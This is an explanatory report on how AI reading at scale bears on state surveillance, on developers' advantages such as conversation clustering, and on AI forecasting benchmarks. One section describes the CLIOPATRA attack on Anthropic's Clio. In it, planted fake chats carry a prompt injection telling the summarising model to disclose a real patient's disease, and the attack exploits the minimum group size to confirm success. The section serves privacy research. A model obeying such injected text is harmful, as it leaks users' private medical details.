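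Barak thinks the safeguards matter more than the wording. Because mass surveillance takes so many requests, the filters don't have to be perfect to prevent it. If a filter caught only one improper request in a thousand, a million of them would still set off about 1,000 alarms. But such requests can pass for ordinary summarising, so a filter might miss nearly all of them. A filter is also unlikely to catch a handful of requests about one dissident. OpenAI had published too little about its filters for outsiders to judge them, and the work is classified.

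### The court rulings

Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different results because the Pentagon had used two different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the first designation. She found that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished the company for protected speech, but did not decide whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected (Guariglia, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

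On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 law on supply chain risks covers a company that shapes how its product works, whatever its motives, and that Anthropic does this each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered only deliberate subversion. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

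If the ruling stands, it will make developers a weaker check on state surveillance, since a company that refuses to allow a use of its model could lose far more than one contract. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

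### The law on bought data

The nearest Supreme Court decisions do not settle whether an agency may have a model go through data it has bought, because they concern data that the government forces companies to hand over. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court required a warrant for seven days of a person's phone location records. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it extended that reasoning to much shorter periods, since even a brief record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

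Agencies argue that these decisions don't apply to purchases. An official who needs a warrant to get someone's movements from a phone company can therefore buy similar records from a broker without one. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have closed much of this gap, passed the House in 2024, but the Senate never took it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in mid-2026.

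The executive branch's own rules leave agencies much freedom. A 2024 framework for data that agencies buy lets each one decide which datasets are sensitive and which protections to apply. On June 5, 2026, the Trump administration withdrew President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security. Its replacement requires agencies to respect privacy law and civil liberties but, as Just Security points out, does not specify how. More detailed rules were due in September. Unless those rules, Congress or the courts impose a limit, an American agency that can afford the data can have a model read it without a judge's approval.

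## What a model's developer can learn that individuals cannot

Developers sell much of what makes mass reading possible. Anyone can pay OpenAI ten cents to have GPT-6 Luna read a million tokens, and anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model. But a developer also has things that customers can't buy in the same form: computing capacity at cost, a stored copy of part of the web, models it hasn't released and its users' conversations.

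### What developers keep for themselves

A developer pays for chips and electricity instead of the list price, and sets its own usage limits. No ordinary customer could get enough capacity to read the indexed web in a month. Google could reserve that much for itself, but it would give up the money those chips could earn from customers.

Anyone can download Common Crawl, a partly outdated copy of part of the web. A company with its own search engine has fresher pages, and a developer that has deals with publishers can use some pages its rivals can't. Customers benefit from these collections through search tools, but only one query at a time, and they can't put a new question to every stored page.

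Outsiders find it harder to judge the value of unreleased models. Anthropic says the few organisations with access to Claude Mythos 5 get fewer restrictions than users of Claude Fable 5, but not a more capable model. A model still in testing may be stronger than anything on sale, but the public learns how much stronger only if the developer publishes its scores.

A model's developer holds its users' conversations with the model, and outsiders have no close substitute for them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025 about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. Many of these messages contain things that people would never post in public. Most messages come from an account the developer already holds, so it doesn't need the methods that unmask pseudonymous writers.

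Outside researchers can study WildChat, a public dataset of conversations that users agreed to share, but it is a poor guide to what people ask the big chatbots. Anthropic found far more requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat than in its own traffic, and more attempts to test a model's limits in another public dataset.

### How Anthropic groups conversations

No staff could read millions of messages a day, so developers have models sort them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations without anyone deciding beforehand what to look for.

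A small model summarises each conversation in a line or so, leaving out personal details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings. A larger model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and short description, and analysts browse the groups from broad topics to narrow ones. The grouping step compares documents with one another, which simple bulk processing does not do.

Clio is cheap to run. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so the million conversations in the main study would have cost under $500. If a typical ChatGPT conversation contains five user messages, which is a guess, grouping every conversation in June 2025 would have cost OpenAI about $256,000 a day at the same rate. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, which are probably less messy than real chats, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing.

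Anthropic's Clio system can reveal patterns that nobody would see in a single conversation. It found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual request broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern led investigators to a coordinated network, which they banned. Anthropic also ran Clio in the months before the 2024 US elections and found accounts producing campaign material. Clio is much less useful for rare events, because one extreme case of misuse doesn't form a group.

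To protect users' privacy, the model leaves private details out of both the first summaries and the group descriptions. The system also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any group whose description still contains private details. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information reached the final groups. The published results also leave out business customers.

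In safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. The company needs that link to ban anyone, but it means the privacy measures limit what analysts see in a given study without limiting what the company can find out.

### An attack on the privacy measures

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, and in August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot programme that lets outside researchers run studies with it. Outside auditors could not identify any users. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that the audit didn't consider an attacker who plants conversations in the data.

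Suppose the system discards groups of fewer than 50 chats, and the attacker knows a person's age, sex and one symptom. The attacker sends Claude 49 copies of a fake chat with the same details, so that the person's real chat is likely to join them in the same group. The fake chats also contain a prompt injection telling the model to include the real patient's disease in the group's description. If the real chat lands elsewhere, the group has only 49 chats and the system discards it. The minimum size, which is meant to protect people, therefore helps the attacker tell whether the attack has worked.

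Annamalai and colleagues tested this on their own copy of Clio, with synthetic medical chats mixed into real ones from WildChat. They recovered the disease in up to 65% of cases and were almost never wrong when they were confident. Fewer chats were vulnerable when the collection was larger.

The live system would be harder to attack. If Anthropic studies one conversation in a thousand, the attacker has to send about 49,000 fake chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own chat usually won't be in it. Annamalai and colleagues accept that an attacker might need millions of conversations, but say malicious users reportedly already send that many. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring stronger filters and tighter access.

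### How OpenAI classifies messages

OpenAI's study sorted messages into fixed categories instead of deriving the categories from the data. Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and mid-2025. A model removed personal details from each message, and then five classifiers, each a model with its own instructions, labelled it. The classifiers also read up to ten earlier messages from the conversation, because a request like "10 more" is unclear on its own.

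By June 2025, 73% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Programming made up 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. In an earlier study of Claude, programming made up 33% of work-related conversations. The two programming figures have different bases, but Claude's users clearly differ from ChatGPT's, so even a developer sees only the part of the public that uses its model.

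No researcher read any of the messages. The study excluded deleted conversations, as well as users who were on business plans, had opted out of training, gave their age as under 18 or weren't logged in. These exclusions protect people but make the sample less representative.

OpenAI compared the messages of about 130,000 users with publicly available information about their jobs and education. A vendor held the job data in a "data clean room", a system in which neither side can see the other's records. The clean room returned results only for groups of at least 100 people, so smaller occupations would have been merged into broader categories. An outsider could collect the same job data from the web but would not have the conversations to compare it with.

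A developer could presumably notice a flu outbreak or a wave of layoffs from its users' questions before the news reported it, but neither study tested this. They show that developers can describe what their users do, which is different from knowing more about the world.

### Forecasts compared with people's

Forecasting is a useful test of whether more reading leads to better judgement, because the answers don't exist yet. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says a model can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

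ForecastBench compares AI systems with the public and with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Its basic measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Language models have overtaken the public at forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the public's median forecast fell from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd in a year. The best model in that sample, GPT-4.5, still trailed superforecasters, scoring 0.101 to their 0.081 (lower is better).

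In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The start-up Cassi AI had the top system, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A real difference could still exist, and the superforecasters had answered their questions two years earlier, in a single round. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time.

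Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, makes the same objection in *Not So Fast*. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, it adds that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and without teams, although research suggests that working in teams would have improved their forecasts. These are real weaknesses in the test, though the company has an interest in the result.

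Another difficulty is that half the questions come from forecasting platforms, including prediction markets, where people bet on events. Forecasters see the platform's price from ten days before their own forecasts are due, and that price is itself a forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how useful that price is on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

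| Forecaster, market questions only | Score in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The test models did hardly better than always answering 50% when they weren't shown the price, and did worse than the price itself when they were. They lacked the tools that competition entries use, so their results understate what a full system can do. But of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi AI and the superforecasters came closest, and each beats the price when tested alone. Much of what looks like forecasting skill on these questions therefore came from the people who had set the price.

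Live tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero means a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
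| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. Adding more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.1, so a developer would gain nothing by running hundreds of mediocre forecasters instead of a few good ones.

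Backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened, are weaker evidence because the model's searches can return pages written after the events. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that narrowly beat superforecasters in such a test, scoring 0.108 to their 0.111. Leaks affected 1.65% of its search results, which could be enough to explain the lead.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reading. The best systems read widely, but they also split up questions, filter what they find and combine several models' forecasts. A test that isolated reading would give the same model ten sources, then a hundred, then a thousand, and score its forecasts each time.

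Models are also less proven on the questions that matter most to governments and companies. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in tests about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasters of both kinds have also underestimated AI. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one. A single miss like this is weak evidence, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but Alexander describes a pattern over several years.

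### Evidence from markets

A forecaster who knew more than everyone else could profit from that knowledge. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one start-up founder says an AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another says theirs beat the stock market by 25%. The article's author believes them, but both claims are self-reported, and people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it.

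Even if both are true, the profits may come more from speed than from judgement. A person needs hours to find a mispriced bet and can put only a few thousand dollars into it before the price corrects, whereas an AI can check hundreds of markets a week. The first founder didn't expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already made most of the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

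Large markets contain less unused information for a model to find. Dominus cites a *Financial Times* test in which AI forecasts of US interest-rate decisions only matched the market's. Prices already reflect what other people have read, and public text should become less profitable to read as more of them use models. Private information would keep its value, which is one reason it matters who holds users' conversations with models. None of this evidence involves a developer trading on its users' conversations or with an unreleased model.

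### Reviews of research

A systematic review tries to find every study on a question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and combine the results. Much of the work is reading, so models ought to help. Suppose a search returns 5,000 abstracts of 250 words each. Two people each reading all of them at average speed would need about 175 hours between them, which would cost $7,900 at $45 an hour, while Luna could read them for 17 cents.

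If 50 of the studies are relevant and the model keeps 95% of them, it misses two or three. If it also wrongly keeps 2% of the others, people have about 100 extra papers to reject. Missing a trial is worse than having extra papers to reject, because it can change the conclusion, so a sensible team would tell the model to keep anything doubtful. These error rates are illustrative. Agents did much worse on LiveDRBench in 2025, where they also had to find the items.

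The later stages, taking the right numbers from each paper and deciding how far to trust it, depend less on reading speed. Models often make findings sound broader than they were. A fair comparison between a model and a human team would count missed studies, wrong numbers and wrong conclusions separately for each, and include the hours people spend checking the model.

### Concentration or diffusion

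One view is that the advantage will concentrate in a few companies, because they have the chips, web pages, user conversations and newest models, and each makes the others more useful. The opposing view is that cheap public models will spread the advantage to individuals, newspapers and watchdogs, who could never afford a staff of analysts. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for a forecast that cited 212 sources and took five minutes, whereas a team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

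The forecasting results suggest that good forecasting will spread beyond the major model developers. Cassi AI, a start-up, ranked above Google DeepMind and xAI in July. Astral Codex Ten cites a Metaculus estimate that good forecasting software improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model, and itself puts the lead of specialised systems over general ones at about six months. A start-up using a public model could therefore keep up with a developer that had a model six months ahead but no such software. However, the developer could build the software too, and it need not enter its best model in a public contest.

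A head start matters more for some tasks than for others. Anthropic's February 2026 model failed on 16% of the questions in BrowseComp, and its July model failed on 9%. Five months would make little difference for sorting posts by topic.

Open-weight models limit how long such a lead can last. In September, AREX-2, which can run on one well-equipped machine, matched Anthropic's February score on the same test. The strongest open-weight models need far more hardware, but a university or a large newspaper could rent it. On this evidence, a developer's lead in search is a matter of months, though search scores may not be a good guide to other abilities.

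Differences in budget matter more when people want to read in bulk. A watchdog with $10,000 could have Luna read 50 million news articles, or GPT-6.2 Astra read 625,000. That is more than enough to read a country's court judgments or a company's filings. Only large companies and states could afford to read the whole indexed web. Most watchdogs have narrower questions, and missing documents would limit them sooner than the price of reading would.

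No published study seems to measure developers' whole advantage directly. A good test would give the same questions to a team inside a company and a team outside it, then give the inside team the company's stored copy of the web, its unreleased model and its users' conversations, one at a time. Only a developer could run this test, and the developer might not want to publish the results.

The case for concentration is strongest for conversations, because falling prices and open-weight models don't help a watchdog that has no access to the text. Anthropic's pilot gives some outside researchers access, but on terms the company sets. Wider access would also make an attack like CLIOPATRA more likely, because anyone who knows what a study will look for can plant conversations that match.
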